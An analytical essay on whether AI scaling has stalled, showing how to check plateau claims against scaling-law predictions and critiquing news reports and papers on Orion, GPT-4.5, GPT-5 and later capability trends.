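Anyone who knows how a larger model performed can check a claimed plateau by comparing the result with the improvement a scaling law predicts, instead of judging by the look of a chart. Several widely read reports since late 2024 have announced that scaling had stalled, mostly without making this comparison.

### Predicting the gain first

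The check has three steps:

1. Fit the law to earlier or smaller models that the developer trained in the same way.
2. Put the actual increase in compute into the law and write down the gain it predicts.
3. Measure the new model's gain on the same quantity, using the same text or the same questions.

A result departs from the scaling law if it misses the law's prediction by more than the uncertainty in the fit. Gwern uses "diminishing returns" to mean such a departure in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

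News reports tend to skip the second step and compare the newest model's gain with the gain from the previous generation. That is fair only if both generations took equal steps in compute. By Ord's estimates, the steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each roughly 70-fold. If the next model uses ten times GPT-4's compute, its step on a logarithmic scale, as a share of the earlier ones, is

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 70} \approx 0.54.$$

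Someone who expects another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is therefore expecting almost twice what the compute should deliver. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, puts the usual step in compute at roughly a hundredfold, which would lower the share of the leap that the compute should deliver to 50%.

The 54% figure applies to anything that gains the same amount from every tenfold increase in compute. Loss gains a little less each time, so the predicted share is lower:

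| Measure | Gain from ten times GPT-4's compute, as a share of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| A score that rises in a straight line on a log-x chart | 54% |
| Loss, by the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues | 46% |
| Loss, by the Chinchilla formula | 32% |
| Loss, by the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues | 30% |

The Chinchilla formula predicts that loss falls by about 0.12 nats from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's, and by about 0.04 more with the next tenfold increase. These figures assume the best split of compute between parameters and text, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text, and its actual size and data imply a loss about 0.03 nats higher. OpenAI has never disclosed how it split GPT-4's compute, but if it did so well, the fall from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.15 nats, and ten times more compute should reduce loss by only about a quarter as much.

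### Undisclosed compute, changed data and faulty runs

Outsiders can rarely complete the check. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so others have to rely on estimates. If we know only that a new model used between three and thirty times its predecessor's compute, the expected improvement is 26% to 80% of a normal step, a range consistent with almost any mediocre result.

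Changes in the training data cause a different problem, because the clear scaling laws hold only for a fixed mix of text. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a post based more on practical experience of training models than on measurements, Beren notes that mathematical writing is often easier for a good model to predict than ordinary web text, because a textbook follows conventions and a blogger may choose odd words for no reason. Suppose a model's loss is 2.2 nats on web text and 1.2 on mathematics. Its average loss is 2.10 on a mix with 10% mathematics and 1.80 on a mix with 40%. That difference, with no change in the model, is more than seven times the improvement that the Chinchilla formula predicts from ten times GPT-4's compute. A developer who changes the mix has to test the old and new models on the same held-out text for the comparison to be meaningful.

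Beren lists several ways training can also go wrong: signals that explode or die out as they pass through the network's layers, a badly chosen learning rate or batch size, an optimiser that stops making progress, and infrastructure problems. A model from a faulty run does fall short of the law, but a sound run with the same compute might not have.

The differences in loss are also tiny at this scale. Suppose a developer uses ten times GPT-4's compute but, because of some fault, the model learns only as much as it would have in a sound run with three times GPT-4's compute. By the Chinchilla formula, its loss would be less than 0.02 nats too high, which is within the random variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs of much smaller models. A company with its own carefully fitted scaling law might notice the shortfall, but a journalist with a few sources inside the company could not.

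### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer summarized a week of disappointing reports about new models in *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. According to The Information, Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff in May that he expected Orion, a model in development, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Employees who had tried Orion said it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, and one employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

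OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. If it had about ten times GPT-4's compute, as Ord estimates, the law predicted a gain about a third to a half as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The employees should therefore have seen roughly the "far smaller" gain that was reported. Treating that smaller gain as a sign that scaling had broken down repeats the mistake people make with logarithmic axes, because it counts a tenfold increase in compute and a 70-fold increase as one generation each.

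The rest of the reporting is harder to dismiss. Orion's failure to meet Altman's expectation in May was a departure from a scaling law only if he based that expectation on a fitted law rather than ordinary optimism, and it is unclear from the reports whether he did. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, relays a possible cause from The Information: companies were running out of high-quality text, and the synthetic data they used to fill the gap made the new model resemble the older ones. A model trained on such data could well do worse than predicted by a law fitted on better data.

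Reuters also reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The word "plateaued" appears only in the reporters' paraphrase. In the direct quotes, he says that the age of scaling has given way to one of "wonder and discovery" and that scaling the right thing matters more than ever. Obsolete notes that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals, so he stood to benefit if people believed scaling had stalled. Altman, who posted "There is no wall", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected scaling to continue while his company was reportedly raising billions of dollars, stood to benefit from the opposite belief. None of the three gave a predicted loss and a measured loss to compare. Platformer wrote that the reports were probably accurate and easy to misread, which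 seems about right.

GPT-4.5 was then poorly received. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That was bad for OpenAI's business, but it doesn't test the scaling law, because the two companies used different data and different further training. A test would require GPT-4.5's loss and OpenAI's forecast of that loss. OpenAI published neither, so it remains unproven whether GPT-4.5 departed from the law.

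*Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, December 2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. In his summary, none of the big labs had made a convincing leap in the nearly two years since GPT-4, which suggested that adding data, parameters and training time no longer worked as it had.

But a full 70-fold step from GPT-4 would take about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, and as far as anyone outside the companies knew, nobody had done a run that large. Almost a year later, You still did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 operations before 2027. Some people thought xAI might already have done one, though other estimates put its largest run closer to 10^26.

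The reason You gave to Transformer was a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and for answering users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year. He considered this unrealistic but thought a new model every three years, with roughly fivefold growth a year, might be feasible. Meanwhile, further training in reasoning offered comparable gains for much less money. A company in this position would have put off the next big pretraining run even if it fully trusted the scaling law.

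### Jack Clark's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the reports in December 2024, just after OpenAI had presented o3. The Decoder quotes his newsletter as saying that everyone who said progress was slowing or scaling was hitting a wall "is wrong". Willison quotes a more careful version, in which Clark allowed that the reports were true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were improving less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought the reports were false in a larger sense, because scaling was continuing through techniques like those behind o3, and the compute used for answering now had to be counted as well as the compute used for training.

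The scaling laws concern the narrow sense, and there Clark conceded more than he needed to. The laws would lead one to expect a smaller gain in score from a smaller step in compute, particularly on tests where the models were already past the steep part of the curve. His larger sense concerns a different kind of scaling. o3 showed that OpenAI had found another way to turn compute into higher scores, which was good evidence against a general stall in AI but no evidence about whether Orion's pretraining had gone to plan.

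Clark also thought the curve had, if anything, steepened. The o3 results could not show that, because OpenAI's chart did not compare o1 and o3 at the same cost.

Lovely changed his mind for similar reasons. In June 2024 he predicted that the next generation would disappoint, and in November he concluded that the returns to scaling up pretraining were plateauing. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* says that the evidence now points to continued and perhaps faster progress, mainly because of the new reasoning models. This revises his view of AI as a whole, but his November claim about pretraining could still be right.

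### The New Yorker's hockey stick

*What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on 12 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, presented the model as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. According to the article, the industry's optimism came from the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which argued that improvements might follow a power law, "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick".

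A hockey-stick curve is flat for most of its length and then turns sharply upward. On linear axes, the loss under the 2020 law falls steeply at first and then flattens. The compute needed to reach a given loss does resemble a hockey stick as the target loss gets lower. In the worked example without a floor, where the loss is 3.00 at one unit of compute, reaching 2.50 takes 38 units, 2.00 takes about 3,300, and 1.50 takes about a million.

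The article's claim misreads the law on this point, and the error affects its conclusion. A reader who believes that the law promised accelerating gains will take any slowdown as proof that it has failed, including the slowdown that Kaplan and colleagues had measured and published.

The article also describes GPT-3 as far better than GPT-2 but gets the difference in size wrong, calling it tenfold. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, nearly 120 times as many, and by Ord's estimates GPT-3 used about 75 times as much compute. If a tenfold increase had produced that improvement, a tenfold increase after GPT-4 should have produced another.

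GPT-5 was a poor test of whether more pretraining compute still helps. According to Epoch's estimates in Transformer, OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The scaling law therefore predicted no gain from pretraining, and any improvement had to come from better methods, better data or further training.

The author, the computer scientist Cal Newport, had a second argument that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, on his own site, he explains that the companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 but saw smaller gains in ability. They therefore turned to post-training, which is further training to improve a finished model at particular kinds of task. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He argues that post-training raised scores on specific benchmarks without producing the broad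 leaps in usefulness that people had come to expect.

This is a reasonable description of what the companies did, and the claim that post-training brings narrower gains may well have been true of the models of mid-2025. But its evidence about the scaling law comes from the Orion reports, which lack the numbers needed to check it. GPT-5's mixed reviews and the petition by more than 4,000 users who wanted the older GPT-4o back are evidence about a product rather than the scaling law.

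### Shukla's scaling wall

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, a December 2025 paper by Hemant Shukla, looks more like a proper check because it has data, a formula and error bands. Shukla fits a curve to accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam and treats 90% as a stand-in for human-like general intelligence. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, then flattens towards a limit near 95%. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to such intelligence.

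The flattening comes from the choice of curve. Shukla first tried polynomials but rejected them because they described existing models without giving any scaling behaviour. He then chose a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off whatever data it is fitted to. He also tried other curves, including the Gompertz, and took their agreement at high compute as a sign that the result was robust. But the ones he names all level off too, as any rising curve eventually must if it is to stay within a test's maximum score of 100%.

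He fitted the sigmoid to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which he placed tenfold apart in compute. Two points cannot determine the height, position and steepness of an S-curve, so he had to assume the rest. Anthropic has not disclosed Claude's compute. Meta trained Llama's 70 billion parameters on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The paper lists about 10^24. Correcting only the Llama figure leaves the two models less than twofold apart, far too close to support a forecast over several tenfold increases in compute.

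The paper assumes a compute scaling exponent of 0.34, which it attributes to Hoffmann and colleagues. In their formula, 0.34 is the exponent for parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.155, well below the paper's error band of 0.26 to 0.42.

The paper's figures for the ceiling are also inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 operations, shrinking by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. From 90% onward, those gains total another 9.4 points, which puts the ceiling above 99%.

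Suppose the curve is right anyway. Going from 90% to 95% would then take 5.6 times the compute, which Shukla presents as a discouraging amount for five points, but it would also halve the number of mistakes. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute, so errors at the supposed wall would be falling much faster than the scaling law would suggest.

The procedure also reverses the usual test of a scaling law, which is to fit the law to older models and check whether newer ones fall short. The paper anchors its curve to a recent model, which leaves no later model to test the forecast on. The early models score higher than the curve predicts, and the paper attributes this to innovations in their architecture or data. Because the paper never measures loss, it could not have detected a departure from the scaling law. Its advice that companies should look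 for gains in better methods and longer thinking may be sensible, but that advice doesn't depend on scaling having stalled.

### What happened to capabilities afterwards

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less likely to flatten just because models have mastered one test. Two of Epoch's pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), give the best scores at four dates. The rates below are calculated from those scores.

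| Period | Rise in the best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) to December 2024 (o1) | 125.8 to 142.3 | 9 |
| December 2024 (o1) to August 2025 (GPT-5) | 142.3 to 150 | 12 |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) to September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 150 to 167 | 16 |

The best score rose by about 25 points in the 21 months after the Orion reports, compared with 16.5 points in the 21 months before. In the 13 months after The New Yorker asked whether AI would get much better, the score rose by 17 points, slightly more than between GPT-4 and o1. Anyone who read either report as a forecast for AI in general was badly misled.

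The period after Shukla's paper is shorter, but it shows no stall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes technical progress as faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) summarizes the survey's conclusion as "accelerating, not plateauing" and cites a rise from 60% to near 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That rise is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Epoch's page on the benchmark, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the hardest ones had tests that rejected correct solutions.

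None of this confirms the scaling law, because the index does not measure loss, most of the companies do not disclose their compute, and the gains came partly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. It is quite possible both that GPT-4.5 fell short of its predicted loss and that AI improved faster afterwards.

### Objections that don't depend on the axes

Some sceptics would not change their minds even if results matched the scaling laws exactly. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats that article's main argument, which is that Kaplan and colleagues measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. The measure could therefore keep improving for ever, as the laws predict, without bringing the comprehension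 that people want. Marcus adds that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and may stop holding.

The first point concerns how useful a reduction in loss is, which doesn't depend on the choice of axis. Marcus's evidence concerns reliability. Elon Musk had said that Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but when Marcus tried Grok 3, its output described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

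A 15-fold increase is 64% of a usual GPT step, and by the Chinchilla formula it lowers the excess loss by about a third. The law does not predict that a model with a third less excess loss will stop making up earthquakes. Grok 3's mistakes therefore count against the people Marcus was really criticizing, who expected scale alone to produce general intelligence, but they are not evidence against the law.

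His position is harder to test than the law, because he does not name a measure of comprehension that would change his mind, and he regards most benchmarks as easy to game. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the fairer tests available. It places models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reports a best score of 0.5% at the test's launch in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, using its standard setup. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only get better at predicting words, though OpenAI did much more to Astra than scale up its pretraining. Marcus had argued in 2025 that longer thinking would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data.

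Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to how much experience current systems need. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) uses driving as an example. Its author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system is not a language model, but language models have the same weakness. By the 2020 scaling formula, halving their loss takes about 1,500 times as much text. LeCun is betting on a different architecture that would learn from less. The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, which is compatible with LeCun's objection.

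Ord's view that each tenfold increase in compute has become less useful is also consistent with the scaling laws. Beren suggests a mechanism. When models are weak, getting better at predicting web pages also makes them better at mathematics and code, because the web contains some of each. Later, better prediction improves these skills less, because a model trained on raw web text has to learn forum styles and celebrity gossip before it gets to the rare pages of advanced mathematics. A further fall in average loss then brings little improvement in the skills people are paying for. Developers can respond by choosing text closer to the skills they want, so the value of a tenfold increase in compute also depends on the data.

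An older projection from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates both sides of Ord's point. CSET estimated that a billion-dollar version of a model would pass only about 80% of its test problems and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. Ten percentage points is a very poor return on a thousandfold increase in cost. But users had already exceeded both pass rates by finding better ways to apply existing models, so the projection was a poor guide to what money could buy.

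The most recent report concerns the supply of text and chips. AI100, a Stanford-based project whose expert panel assesses the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises its finding that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years, but new high-quality data are running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The Living Library cites projections that high-quality human-written text could run out between 2026 and 2032.

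This is a claim about what developers can feed into the formula, and the formula can show what a shortage would do. At 10^26 operations, the best split calls for about 39 trillion tokens. Suppose that is all the text there is, and that developers spend all further compute on larger models:

| Increase in compute | Fall in loss with enough text | Fall in loss with text capped | Share of the gain that remains |
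|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 83% |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 54% |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 35% |

A shortage of text would cause a real plateau, visible on any axes, but it would set in gradually. Most of the gain from the first tenfold increase would remain, and repeated or synthetic text would reduce the effect for a while. A developer who fitted a compute law to results from years when text was plentiful would see later results depart from it, even though the formula for parameters and data still held.

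Like Ord, the panel complains about cost. It says that AI "is not yet paying its way" and finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Yet *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) includes among the report's twelve takeaways that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it is sustained, the next five should surprise us just as much. The panel can hold both views because it expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.
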